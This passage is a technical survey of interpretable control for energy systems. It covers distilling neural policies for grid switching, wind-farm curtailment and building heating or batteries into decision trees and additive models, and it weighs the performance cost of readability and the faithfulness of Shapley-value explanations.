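where p_k is the share of the node's states that carry action k. Suppose ten recorded states carry action A six times and action B four times, an impurity of 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48. A test puts five of the A states on one side (impurity 0) and the other five states, one A and four B, on the other (impurity 0.32). The average is now 0.16, so the test is a good one. The algorithm then repeats the search on each side until it reaches a size limit or further tests stop helping.

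### Early trees on the French and Québec grids

Decades ago, power engineers were already fitting decision trees directly to simulated grid data rather than to a neural network's outputs. *Decision Tree Based Transient Stability Method* (Wehenkel and Pavella, 1994) used 2,000 simulated states of the French high-voltage grid to predict whether a large plant in Normandy would stay in step with the other generators after a short circuit. Typical trees had 15 to 30 nodes and misjudged 1 to 2 per cent of new states. For the most severe fault, always predicting "stable" would have misjudged only about 8 per cent of the states, the share that were unstable.

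*Machine-Learning Approaches to Power-System Security Assessment* (Wehenkel, 1997) describes a larger tree for Hydro-Québec, with 57 tests and 58 leaves. It misclassified 4.3 per cent of new states, compared with 2.4 per cent for a neural network trained on the same data, but engineers could check its limits against their own knowledge. For example, with 12 voltage-support devices in service, the tree classed every state with more than 8,761 MW on the James Bay corridor as unstable. Wehenkel thought that engineers could appraise and criticise such rules more easily, but knew of no large-scale industrial use at the time.

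These trees only assessed states, so an error on one state did not affect the next state they were given. A tree that operates switches, however, changes the grid and therefore its own future inputs.

### Why an accurate copy can fail in use

Suppose a tree makes a wrong switch at 10:00. By 10:05 the grid is in a condition the teacher would have avoided, so the recorded data contain nothing like it. The tree is now more likely to make another mistake, which takes the grid further from anything in the data.

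*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a student that errs with probability ε in the states its teacher visits can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps when it runs by itself. A day has 288 five-minute steps. With ε at 0.001, the student would make about 0.3 mistakes a day if it met only the teacher's states, but in the worst case it could make about 83. The worst case is much smaller if the system soon returns to normal after a mistake.

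Their remedy, called DAgger (dataset aggregation), adds training data from the states that the student itself reaches. Engineers fit a first student, let it run the simulator, and record what the teacher would have done in each state. They add these corrections to the old data, fit a new student and repeat, then keep the student that does best in validation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the resulting student as robust to the drift between the teacher's states and its own. Corrections are easy to get in distillation because the teacher is a program that can label as many states as the engineers like.

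The number of extra mistakes now grows with T instead of T². But DAgger counts every disagreement equally, even though a wrong switch may do no harm at a quiet hour, while one during an overload may black out the grid and forfeit all later reward.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, dealt with this in an algorithm called VIPER. It keeps DAgger's loop of corrections and gives each state s a weight:

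w(s) = V\*(s) − min_a Q\*(s, a)

V\*(s) is the total future reward if the teacher controls the system from s onwards. Q\*(s, a) is the total if the controller first takes action a and the teacher then takes over. The weight is therefore the reward lost by taking the worst possible action in that state. In a quiet hour, V\* might be 100 and the worst action might still yield 98, giving a weight of 2. With a line about to trip, V\* might be 90 and the worst action might yield 10, giving a weight of 80. VIPER resamples the training data in proportion to these weights, so the second state is drawn 40 times as often as the first and the tree uses more of its limited nodes on states like it. If a teacher supplies only a probability for each action, VIPER uses the logarithm of that probability in place of Q\*.

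VIPER reached a perfect score on the video game Pong with a decision tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. The mathematical guarantee covers only a related algorithm, so the evidence for VIPER itself is experimental.

Bastani and colleagues repaired a faulty tree that VIPER had produced for a simplified Pong game. The tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in 50 test games, but an automatic solver found a starting position from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position, so the distillation had introduced the fault. The researchers found the region where the tree chose a clearly bad action and added one test at the top of the tree. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Both the search and the repair are far easier in this game than they would be on a power grid, because the game has only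 five state variables and its physics are known exactly.

### A tree that switches a 14-substation grid

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) applies distillation to the switching problem. The simulated grid, a standard small test case in Grid2Op, has 14 substations, 20 lines, 6 generators and 11 loads. The controller has 219 possible actions, most of which change how equipment connects inside a substation. Each line, plant and customer at a substation connects to one of two busbars, and moving some of them to the other busbar reroutes the current. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations* (Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini) illustrates how splitting a substation this way can relieve an overloaded line.

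The teacher was a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained for 200,000 steps. Its reward favoured survival and spare line capacity and penalised overloads, illegal actions and grid failure. Dmitruka and Freivalds then recorded its behaviour, but kept only states in which at least one line's loading exceeded 0.85. The controller starts to intervene at about 0.9, so this threshold keeps the states shortly before a decision is due and leaves out the long quiet periods.

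For each state they drew three actions from the teacher's probabilities, so the same state could appear in the data with conflicting actions. They fitted a decision tree limited to 100 leaves and a random forest, which combines the outputs of 100 larger trees. They did not use VIPER's corrections. All the data came from states the teacher had reached, so only a run in the simulator could show whether the students would reach states they handled badly.

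They tested each controller on 100 episodes held out from training. An episode lasts three weeks (6,048 five-minute steps) unless the grid fails first.

| Controller | Episodes that lasted three weeks | Mean steps survived | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3 | 1,584 | 1,822 |
| Neural network (teacher) | 37 | 3,884 | 4,530 |
| Decision tree | 59 | 4,728 | 5,584 |
| Random forest | 59 | 4,728 | 5,581 |

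The tree chose the teacher's most probable action in 78.3 per cent of test states and one of its three most probable actions in 99.9 per cent. The forest chose the most probable action in only 63.3 per cent but kept the grid running just as long, so agreement with the teacher was evidently a poor guide to performance. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) similarly reports that a neural network trained to copy rule-based controllers did so with limited accuracy but ran the grid only slightly worse than they did.

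The tree could beat its teacher because the teacher was only partly trained. Entropy, a measure of how random a policy's choices are, fell during training from 5.35, close to an even choice among all 219 actions, to 1.40, equivalent to an even choice among about four. When several actions had similar probabilities, the teacher picked among them at random and sometimes took a worse one. The tree outputs the most common answer in each leaf, which removes most of that randomness. Dmitruka and Freivalds also suggest that the tree benefited from using its capacity only on stressed states, and that trees are particularly good at handling on-or-off facts, such as which busbar a line is on.

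These results don't show that trees beat neural networks, because they compare the tree with only one network, which had not finished learning, on one small grid. It would be more informative to compare the tree with the same network always taking its most probable action, and with a network trained for longer, but the comparison includes neither. Dmitruka and Freivalds expect that longer training or a network designed for grid-shaped data could change the result.

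On other tasks, distilled trees have scored both above and below their teacher networks. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled ten trained networks into decision trees on standard control benchmarks. On one lunar-landing task, the tree scored 233 and its teacher 149. On a simulated two-legged walker, the tree scored 1,815 and its teacher 3,917.

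The grid tree might also improve with better training data, because three random draws only crudely show how the teacher rated the actions. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) compared single answers like these with soft labels, which show how several actions rate, and found that soft labels produced significantly better grid controllers. Its students were neural networks, so it is unclear whether trees would gain as much.

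Survival counts also don't measure the risk from brief overloads. In one scenario, the tree lasted the full three weeks but briefly loaded a line to more than 120% of its limit. Grid2Op allows short overloads, so the episode counted as a complete success. On a real grid, someone would have to check whether the line could carry that load for that long. Dmitruka and Freivalds call the tree a candidate controller and say it would need contingency checks and hard filters on its actions.

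The tree also relied on different inputs than the teacher network did. The researchers shuffled one input at a time and measured how much this affected each controller. The network depended mainly on line loadings, and the tree mainly on which busbar each element was connected to. Reading the tree is therefore a poor way to learn how the network worked, but it does reveal a weakness in the tree itself. A rule based on busbar positions may fail when the same positions occur with different power flows. An engineer can see this from the tree's first few tests and simulate those cases.

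### When a tree becomes too large to read

The grid tree has 199 nodes (99 tests and 100 leaves) and a depth of 18. An operator could learn its top levels in a few minutes. In the drawing of those levels, a single leaf covers 89.6 per cent of the samples and always gives action 147, which reconfigures substation 8. Most of the smaller leaves in the drawing give action 67, which reconfigures substation 3.

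The remaining tenth of the samples is spread over dozens of leaves. These are the less common states, where a readable controller is most needed. A figure like 89.6 per cent measures how readable the tree is on a typical stressed day.

The big leaf may also be simple partly because it doesn't reproduce some of the teacher's choices. The teacher chose action 147 about 2,700 times and action 67 about 1,540 times, so there were at least 4,240 samples. A leaf with 89.6 per cent of them holds at least 3,800. If both figures refer to the same samples, the teacher chose an action other than 147 for at least 1,100 of the samples in that leaf.

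The rest of the tree may add little to its performance. Over the 100 episodes the tree survived 472,802 steps and the forest 472,804, despite their very different structures, most likely because both apply the same few switches nearly all the time. Running a controller that takes action 147 whenever a line is heavily loaded and otherwise does nothing would test this. If that controller survived as long, most of the tree's 199 nodes would be unnecessary, and the episodes would provide little evidence about whether those nodes are right.

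Whether 199 nodes is too many depends on what the reader needs to do. An investigator tracing one decision follows at most 18 tests, which software can print next to the log entry. An engineer looking for every condition under which the tree would open a particular line has to collect all the leaves with that action, each with up to 18 conditions. An operator predicting the next action without a computer has to remember the whole tree. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) judges interpretability by this last task. It accepts that anyone can compute the rules behind a VIPER tree's decision, but argues that deep trees are not interpretable because people cannot work through them unaided.

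The forest fails on all three counts. It has 190,628 nodes, and a single decision combines 100 paths, many of them dozens of tests long. It performed no better than the single tree, so there is no reason to run it.

Node counts also don't measure how hard each node is to read. *Sparse Oblique Decision Tree for Power System Security Rules Extraction and Embedding* (2020) points out that a shallow tree which tests one variable at a time often cannot capture a complex security rule. It proposes testing a weighted sum of a few variables instead, such as whether 0.6 times the flow on line A plus 0.4 times the flow on line B exceeds 500 MW. This can shorten the tree, but each test takes more thought. Engineers may find such a sum natural if it has a physical meaning, as in the Hydro-Québec tree, which adjusted the flow limit for the number of voltage-support devices and so matched what its engineers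 already knew. Sums with no such meaning could make a short tree harder to check than a longer one that tests single variables.

### What pruning can remove

Engineers can often prune a tree, making it smaller during or after fitting. Wehenkel and Pavella found that a stricter rule for adding tests cut one tree from 63 nodes to 19, while its error rate fell from 1.5 to 1.3 per cent. They warned that an over-large tree can hide the important relationships among more or less random details.

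A pruned controller tree has to be tested in the simulator again, because a small change in its actions may have large effects later. Ringer and Tokic built their method around this retesting. The safest cut merges two neighbouring leaves that give the same action, which does not change the tree's behaviour. They also tried limiting the tree's depth and replacing nodes in which one action already dominates.

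Their third method, which did best on most tasks, removes the nodes that the tree uses least. The program runs the tree, counts the visits to each node and deletes a batch of the least visited. It then runs the shorter tree and accepts the cut only if the average reward has not fallen too far below the previous tree's, or below a fixed floor. If the cut fails, the program splits the batch in half and tries again, until it has isolated the nodes that matter. It records every accepted cut and its measured effect, so an auditor can follow how the short tree came from the long one.

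On a simple balancing task, the method cut a tree from eight leaves to six without losing performance. A version of the lunar-landing task with continuous thrust was harder. The full tree of 1,024 leaves earned 90 per cent of the teacher's reward, a tree of 126 leaves earned 62 per cent, and one of 32 leaves earned 78 per cent. Rewards varied so much between runs that the rise from 62 to 78 per cent may be due to chance. On most tasks, the reward fell slowly at first as the tree shrank, and then sharply.

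Ringer and Tokic note that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, and they rely on the reward check to protect them. Relying on that check is dangerous on a grid because rare emergencies barely affect the average reward, so the program could delete the rules for handling them and report no loss. Engineers would have to test every cut on a separate set of dangerous cases, or exempt the branches that handle those cases.

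The number of leaves is also only a stand-in for readability. Ringer and Tokic ran no user study, and they note that people may find a larger tree easier to read if its variables are clearer. A direct test would give control-room staff a tree and a new grid condition, and measure whether they can predict its action or spot a planted fault in the time they would have on shift. Dmitruka and Freivalds did not run such a test either, so their claim that operators could audit their tree rests on its size and the kind of variables it uses.

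## What readability costs in performance

The performance lost to readability is the difference between a black box and a readable model that do the same task with the same data. The few studies of energy systems that allow this comparison report very different losses. A readable controller for a wind farm kept most of the savings of the neural network it was trained to imitate, while a decision tree trained to imitate another model in running a building's battery kept about 5 per cent of that model's profit.

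### A wind farm that responds to the imbalance price

*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison, using data from Norther, a 370 MW offshore wind farm in Belgium.

A wind farm sells its output a day ahead on the basis of a forecast, and the forecast is usually somewhat wrong. The system operator settles the difference for each quarter-hour:

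payment to the farm = imbalance price × (energy produced − energy sold)

The price tends to be positive when the grid is short of power and negative when it has too much. A farm can therefore earn money and help the grid by cutting its output when the price is likely to be negative, a practice known as implicit balancing. Belgium's system operator encourages this and Germany prohibits it, according to *Every minute counts* (Bruninx, Karimi Madahi and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the same farm.

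Suppose the farm has sold 200 MW, the wind allows 240 MW and the price is −€100 per megawatt-hour. If the farm produces everything it can, it has a surplus of 10 megawatt-hours over the quarter-hour and pays €1,000. If it cuts its output to 150 MW, it is 12.5 megawatt-hours short and earns €1,250. But nobody knows the price until the quarter-hour is over, and Norther is large enough to change it. If the cut overshoots, turning the grid's surplus into a shortage, and the price ends at +€80, the farm pays €1,000 instead.

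The controller chooses a new output level every minute. The neural policy and its readable students use the same five inputs: the latest published estimate of the price, a forecast of the grid's imbalance, the farm's surplus or shortfall so far in the quarter-hour, its current forecast error, and the minute. Bruninx and colleagues trained the controllers on the 18 months from January 2022 and tested them on the second half of 2023, all in a simulator that recalculates the price when the farm changes its output. They did not deploy any controller on the real farm.

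### A controller made of curves and surfaces

The best readable student was an explainable boosting machine, which in spite of its name is interpretable in itself and needs no separate explanation. It is an additive model with the formula

E[y] = β₀ + Σ f_i(z_i) + Σ f_ij(z_i, z_j)

Here y is the action, the change in output relative to the amount sold, and E[y] is the model's prediction of y. β₀ is a constant and the z's are the inputs. Each f_i is a curve that depends on one input, and each f_ij is a surface that depends on two. The training algorithm builds these curves and surfaces from many shallow decision trees, taking the inputs in turn and fitting each new tree to the remaining error. The trees for one input add up to a single curve, so an engineer can look at a plot of it instead of the trees.

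The engineer explains an action by listing the value of each term. In one example, the controller cut output by 35.2 MW. The largest contribution came from a price between −€150 and −€200. Several other terms partly offset it, one of them because the forecast grid surplus was only moderate. These terms are the controller's actual calculation, unlike a post-hoc explanation of a neural network, which might look much the same.

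The curves also showed, unexpectedly, that the controller cut output more sharply at estimated prices between −€150 and −€200 than at those just above or below that range. The neural policy did the same. Bruninx and colleagues found that the final price was more likely to be negative when the estimate lay in that range. They suggest that other companies' controllers may react only at lower prices, so fewer of them have acted at that point. If so, the rule could stop working when those companies change their settings, which an owner who has seen the curve knows to watch for.

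The full model has five curves and ten surfaces, one for every pair of inputs. Besides transparency, Bruninx and colleagues required that a market expert be able to justify every effect to the system operator and the farm's owner. One curve raised output whenever the farm had a surplus so far and lowered output whenever it had a shortfall. This makes sense if the controller caused the shortfall by cutting output, because cutting further continues the same strategy. But a shortfall can also come from a bad forecast, which is no reason to cut output further. The researchers replaced this curve with a surface that also takes the forecast error into account.

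After this pruning, one curve and six surfaces remained. The model still takes some effort to read. The price appears in the curve and three of the surfaces, so anyone who wants to know the effect of a lower price has to add up four terms.

The researchers also gave some training cases more weight than others, as VIPER does. Their value-weighted distillation minimises

(1/M) Σ ω(g_i) (a_i − â_i)²

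where M is the number of recorded cases, a_i the teacher's action in case i and â_i the student's. The weight ω(g_i) grows with g_i, the money at stake. Bruninx and colleagues measured g_i as the extra profit over a simple price-threshold controller, because in some quarter-hours every controller loses money. The student therefore learns most from the cases in which the teacher did well. VIPER's weights depend instead on how much the worst possible action would lose, so they are better suited to preventing disasters.

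### What each step towards readability cost

The threshold controller, a common type in industry, produces as much as the wind allows if the price estimate is above €230 and as little as possible if it is below −€186. Otherwise it tries to produce the amount sold. The savings below are relative to a wind farm that always produces as much as it can.

| Controller | Mean imbalance cost (€ per MW of capacity per quarter-hour) | Saving |
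|---|---|---|
| No control | 3.22 | – |
| Price threshold | 1.47 | 54% |
| Decision tree, depth 3 | 0.75 | 77% |
| Full additive model | 0.36 | 89% |
| Additive model, expert-pruned and value-weighted | 0.58 | 82% |
| Neural policy (teacher) | 0.21 | 93% |

The pruned model costs €0.37 more than the neural policy. A year has 35,040 quarter-hours, so for this farm the gap is 0.37 × 370 × 35,040, or about €4.8 million a year. This figure is extrapolated from the test results and assumes that the six-month test period was typical.

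About €1.9 million of that comes from requiring a transparent form, which raises the cost from 0.21 to 0.36. The other €2.9 million or so comes from keeping only effects that an expert can justify. An owner who needs to see what the controller does, but doesn't need a reason for every effect, could use the full model and avoid this larger part. Value weighting already lowers that part by roughly €650,000 a year. Without it, the pruned model costs 0.63.

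The same arithmetic gives the pruned model an advantage of about €11.5 million a year over the threshold controller. Bruninx and colleagues say that companies rarely deploy neural controllers for this task because these are black boxes. For a company that would never use one, the €4.8 million loss relative to a neural controller is irrelevant, and the readable model is a gain of about €11.5 million.

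The €1.9 million may overstate the cost of transparency, because some of it may have been lost through imitating the teacher, whether or not the student was readable. Even LightGBM, a black-box student that combines many decision trees, reproduced only 72 per cent of the variation in the teacher's actions, compared with 61 per cent for the full additive model and 45 per cent for the tree of depth 3. The study doesn't give LightGBM's imbalance cost, which would have shown how much money was lost to imitation alone.

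Chance in training also affects the comparison. In *Every minute counts*, the costs from five runs of the same neural algorithm had a standard deviation of 0.09, though the runs differed only in their random starting point. The gap between the full additive model and the neural policy is 0.15, so another run could easily have made it much smaller or larger.

However, the teacher was not the best available black box. The companion study gave neural policies nine inputs and tested them on the same half-year. Two algorithms reached average costs of −0.02 and −0.12, meaning they earned a small revenue. The pruned model's average cost is 0.70 higher than the better of these, a gap of about €9.1 million a year. Readability does not account for the whole gap, because the best policy also used a different algorithm. But a short list of inputs helps make a model readable, so the teacher's average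 cost of 0.21 may already include some of the cost of readability.

All these amounts also depend on the rules of the market. The companion study simulated a Belgian price formula that has since changed.

How often the controller could act mattered more here than the choice of model. The best neural policy had a cost of 1.78 when it could set only one output level per quarter-hour. The plain threshold rule achieved a lower cost, 1.47, by acting every minute.

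### A heat pump and a battery

Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, distilled a neural controller for a simulated heat pump that warms a building. The controller has four inputs (the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the lowest comfortable temperature) and chooses from five power levels. Its reward falls as discomfort and the cost of electricity rise.

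The student begins as a soft decision tree, in which each test sends a case left with some probability and right with the rest. This lets an algorithm improve the tests by small adjustments, as it does with a neural network. Afterwards, each test keeps only its most heavily weighted input and becomes an ordinary yes-or-no question. The new method extends the branch whose decisions differ most from the teacher's, so it adds tests where the decision is hard, whereas earlier methods filled every branch to the same depth.

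The researchers compared trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests, using two months of data for training and 14 days for evaluation. With enough tests, the uneven trees came closer to the teacher's average daily reward than full trees of the same size did. The loss in performance from using a readable tree appears small, but the paper shows the rewards only as box plots, so there is no exact figure. The 14-day evaluation is also too short to cover a heating season.

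Soft trees did much worse on the wind farm. Bruninx and colleagues found that a soft tree of depth 3 reproduced 56 per cent of the variation in the teacher's actions when it averaged all its leaves, but averaging makes each decision hard to explain. The readable version, which used only the most probable leaf, reproduced 27 per cent.

The loss in performance was by far the largest in the building study. In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a battery in a solar-equipped office building on a campus in Karlsruhe. They had data from June to September 2024 and kept a fifth of it, about 19 days, for testing. The profits are relative to the building's existing control.

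| Controller | Profit (€) |
|---|---|
| Best neural policy | 568.49 |
| Decision tree copied from it | 29.34 |
| Existing control | 0 |
| Decision tree copied from the existing control | −1,420.42 |

The researchers conclude that the trees cannot replace the neural policies, but they would accept the better tree as a transparent substitute for the existing control.

Much of the loss may come from how the trees were made. The neural policy could choose any current between −60 and +60 amperes, but its tree could only charge, discharge or do nothing, so it could not learn how strongly to charge. The tree copied from the existing control also did €1,420 worse than that control. If the copying was that poor, the €539 gap between the neural policy and its tree is weak evidence about readable models in general.

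The neural result is also uncertain. Training the best policy without humidity as an input cut its profit from €568 to €32.50, while training it without the building's current demand raised the profit to €591. There is no obvious reason a battery controller should need humidity more than demand. The researchers also tuned the random starting point, so the best policy's performance may be partly due to luck.

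### Why the cost is small in one task and large in another

The wind farm and the heat pump each have a few inputs with clear meanings. The battery controller has 21 inputs, including forecasts of price and demand for the next hour, but a tree of depth 5 can test at most five of them per decision.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, found a similar pattern in a much larger experiment outside the energy field. They distilled neural policies into about 40,000 linear formulas, trees and very small neural networks. These simpler policies almost always matched the originals on simple control tasks, but on average they did worse on simulated robots and Atari games. The number of variables describing the situation was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be. Fairly simple policies could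 win at Pong, which has 20 variables, but none of the distilled policies solved Seaquest, which has 180. The small neural networks failed at Seaquest too, so the policies' limited size was as much an obstacle as the need for readability. Kohler and colleagues measured simplicity by a program's length and running time and did not test it on people.

How the variables combine also matters. Each term in an additive model with curves and surfaces uses at most two inputs, so the model cannot exactly represent a rule that cuts output by 50 MW only when three conditions hold together and otherwise does nothing. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as weak where such higher-order interactions dominate, but competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when there is little of it. On the wind farm, LightGBM's better fit suggests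 that some higher-order interactions exist, but they cannot have improved performance much, since the full additive model came within 0.15 of the teacher.

A readable model also loses less performance when the same few actions recur, as they did in the switching tree for the 14-substation grid. Control of a heat pump with five levels is similar. A controller that has to set a battery's exact current is harder to simplify.

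Long planning raises the possible cost because early mistakes affect later decisions. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) proves a limit on what a student can lose compared with a teacher that always takes its most probable action. If the student disagrees in a fraction ε of the states that the teacher visits, it loses at most

2 R_max ε / (1 − γ)²

where R_max bounds the reward in one step and γ is the weight on later rewards. The most that any policy could earn in total is R_max/(1 − γ). With ε at 0.001, the student can therefore lose up to 2 per cent of that maximum if γ is 0.9, and up to 20 per cent if γ is 0.99. These are worst cases, and real losses may be far smaller.

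The wind farm needs only a very short planning horizon because it can't save unused wind for later. Bruninx and colleagues therefore treated each quarter-hour as a separate problem with 15 decisions. With a battery, each decision affects how much energy is left, so discharging at noon may leave it empty at six.

### What an average can hide

Readable and opaque controllers with the same average score may still differ in rare or unmeasured ways. On the wind farm, rare financial losses were no worse with the additive models than with the neural policy. The worst quarter-hour cost about €193 per MW with the additive models and €196 with the neural policy, or between €71,000 and €73,000 for the whole farm. The pruned model mainly missed large gains, earning at most €73 per MW in a quarter-hour, compared with up to €114 for the neural policy.

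Financial results don't capture every effect on the grid, however. *Every minute counts* retrained its best neural policy to avoid rare large losses. The average cost hardly changed (−0.07 and −0.09 for two versions, compared with −0.12), but overshoots fell by 16 to 27 per cent on average. The distillation study doesn't report the number of overshoots, so it doesn't show whether the readable controllers push the grid from surplus into shortage more often than their teacher.

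In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026), a shallow decision tree balanced a pendulum as well as its neural teacher, but it switched rapidly between extreme actions where the teacher acted smoothly. On a real machine, this switching could cause wear that the score does not measure.

Engineers can also set the acceptable loss in advance and then look for the smallest decision tree that stays within it. *dtControl2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems whose states and probabilities engineers can fully specify. In one example, a robot has to cross a slippery hillside without hitting an obstacle. A tree that copied the best controller exactly had 33 nodes. Removing decisions for states the robot never reaches cut the tree to 21 nodes with no loss. When the chance of success was allowed to fall by 0.001,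 five nodes were enough. With an allowance of 0.01, nearly half of the test problems needed only one node.

The tool checks each tree against the full model of the system, so the guarantee is sound. But like pruning by average reward, it makes the tree smaller by dropping decisions that rarely matter. If the goal were to get through a day without a blackout, an allowance of 0.001 could mean one extra blackout every 1,000 days. A large grid also has too many states for anyone to write down a full model.

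### Is there always a trade-off?

Some later evidence on prediction supports Rudin's claim that the trade-off is a myth. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the trade-off. Its own benchmark tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets but included no black box for comparison. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were best at predicting numbers, but no method was consistently best at sorting cases into classes. A study that tries only one readable method can therefore overstate the loss in performance. On the wind farm, a researcher who had stopped at the depth-3 tree would have put the gap at 0.54 instead of 0.15.

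For control, the argument that no trade-off exists rests partly on a 2022 proof by Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin, cited by Kohler and colleagues, that a small decision tree can always solve a certain kind of maze optimally. Each test in such a tree may combine several variables, and Kohler and colleagues ask how anyone can be sure that people find it readable. The proof also does not cover batteries. The wind farm has the kind of data that Rudin's claim covers, five meaningful variables in a table, but its readable models still cost more than the neural policy, although the full additive model costs only slightly more.

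The claim that readability always reduces performance rests on a simple argument. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) notes that readable forms can usually express fewer policies than neural networks can. If a network can represent every readable policy and many others, the best network must perform at least as well as the best readable policy.

A readable policy can outperform a neural network in practice because training rarely finds the best network. Dmitruka and Freivalds's decision tree kept its grid running longer than the half-trained network it was trained to imitate. In experiments by Kohler and colleagues, only policies of at least a certain simplicity could win at Pong, perhaps because a simple form keeps a model from learning chance patterns in the training data. Even in the building study, the tree earned €29, while two of the four neural policies in the results table lost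 €21 and €132.

An owner can't determine from any of these studies how much performance a particular plant would lose by using a readable policy. To measure that loss, engineers would have to train the neural policy several times from different starting points, try more than one readable form on the same inputs, and include a black-box student so that they can subtract the performance lost through copying.

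## Explaining a black box after the fact, and what operators can do with the explanation

An owner who finds a readable controller too costly can keep the black box and rely on post-hoc explanations. These explanations are worth having only if they match what the controller computed and help someone make a better decision. Researchers have studied the first condition more than the second, and almost none have tested explanations on people who run grids.

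### Permutation importance and Shapley values

Permutation importance measures how much a model relies on one input across many cases. Engineers score the model on a set of data, shuffle the values of one input among the cases, and score it again:

importance of input j = original score − score with input j shuffled

Suppose a model is right in 94 per cent of hours about whether a line will be overloaded. If shuffling the load values lowers this to 71 per cent and shuffling the wind values lowers it to 88 per cent, load has an importance of 23 points and wind 6. Dmitruka and Freivalds used this kind of shuffling to compare their switching tree with its teacher. The importance score is an average, so it cannot explain a single decision, and an input that matters only in emergencies gets a low score.

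Shapley values divide a single output among the inputs. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, devised them in 1953 to divide the gains of a group among its members. Here the inputs are the members, and v(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in the set S are known. With n inputs in a set N, the credit for input i is

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

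The second bracket is the change in output from adding input i to the inputs already known. The first is a weight that makes every order of adding inputs count equally.

Suppose a controller tells a plant to raise its output by 50 MW based on load and wind. The value v is 0 with neither input known, 10 with load alone, 20 with wind alone, and 50 with both. Load adds 10 if it comes first and 30 if it comes after wind, so its credit is the average, 20. Wind adds 20 or 40, so its credit is 30. Shapley values always add up to the total, here 50. But 20 of the 50 MW appear only when both inputs are known, and the method splits those 20 evenly between load and wind.

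An exact calculation needs v for every subset of the inputs. Two inputs have four subsets, but 37 inputs have about 137 billion, so software tests a small sample and estimates the rest.

### Shapley values for grid controllers

*Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applied Shapley values to a learned policy for controlling a transmission grid in an emergency. *XRL-LLM* (2026), a study of voltage control, reports that the values showed which measurements most influenced the emergency actions, but criticises the earlier work for presenting them only as lists of numbers and not checking them in a physical simulation.

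*XRL-LLM* applied such a check to its own controller, a neural network that switches capacitor banks and transformer taps on a simulated distribution network. The controller's 37 inputs are the voltages at 33 points and the states of four devices. The researchers estimated the Shapley values from 80 samples per decision and selected the three inputs with the largest values. They then changed the load at the point concerned to move its voltage towards normal, recalculated the whole network and tested whether the controller chose a different action.

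The action changed in 52 per cent of these tests under light load and 81 per cent under critical load. The overall rate was 66 per cent, so correcting a supposedly important voltage made no difference in about a third of the tests. Even when the action did change, the corrected voltage may not have been the cause, because changing the load at one point also moves the voltages elsewhere, and any of those might have changed the action. The right comparison is with inputs that have low Shapley values, because if correcting those changed the action almost as often, the ranking would be of little use.

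Engineers can still learn from Shapley values when they have time to investigate them. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) applies them to a controller for industrial compressed air. Averages over many decisions show which inputs matter, and plots against the raw measurements show whether the controller responds in a physically sensible way. Breakdowns of single decisions help debug unusual cases.

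### Inputs that move together

Grid measurements are closely linked, so how credit is divided among them is partly a matter of convention. Suppose two sensors, A and B, measure the same flow and always agree. A neural network reads only A and orders 50 MW. To compute v for B alone, the software has to fill in a value for A, and there are two common ways to do so.

It can draw A from past data without regard to B. Knowing B then changes nothing, so A gets 50 MW of credit and B gets none. Or it can draw A only from past cases in which B had its present value. B then reveals A completely, so v is 50 for either sensor alone, and each gets 25 MW. The credits add up to 50 MW both ways, so a correct total can't guarantee that the breakdown is faithful, although *XRL-LLM* treats it as a guarantee.

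Ignoring the link between the sensors better shows which input the neural network uses. But it also feeds the neural network combinations that can't occur, such as A high and B low, and the output there may be meaningless because nothing in training resembled them. *XRL-LLM* accounts for this problem when it tests its explanations by recalculating the grid, since altering one voltage alone would be physically impossible. But the sampling behind its Shapley values mixes voltages from different states, so it has the same weakness.

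Permutation importance has a different flaw, which is that it can make two linked sensors both look unimportant even though the network could not work without the pair. If a network uses the average of A and B, shuffling one does limited damage because the other still carries the information. Engineers can reduce the problem by shuffling linked inputs together, but they then learn only how important the group is.

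### A convincing explanation can be wrong

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, and plausible if it makes sense to the reader. A reader can judge plausibility directly but usually cannot judge faithfulness.

In *XRL-LLM*, a language model receives the voltages, the chosen action, the three largest Shapley values and some background on the network, and writes a justification for the action. A language model also graded the explanations, and no operator took part. The written explanations scored 4.13 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.09 for sentences from a fixed template and 2.46 for the bare values. On whether an operator could act on the explanation, they scored 4.29 and the template scored 2.35.

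The language model had no access to the controller's calculation. It wrote a physical explanation from three numbers, and the grader assessed whether that explanation was accurate, useful, complete and concise. A fluent explanation that gave good engineering reasons would score well even if the controller had acted for a bad reason.

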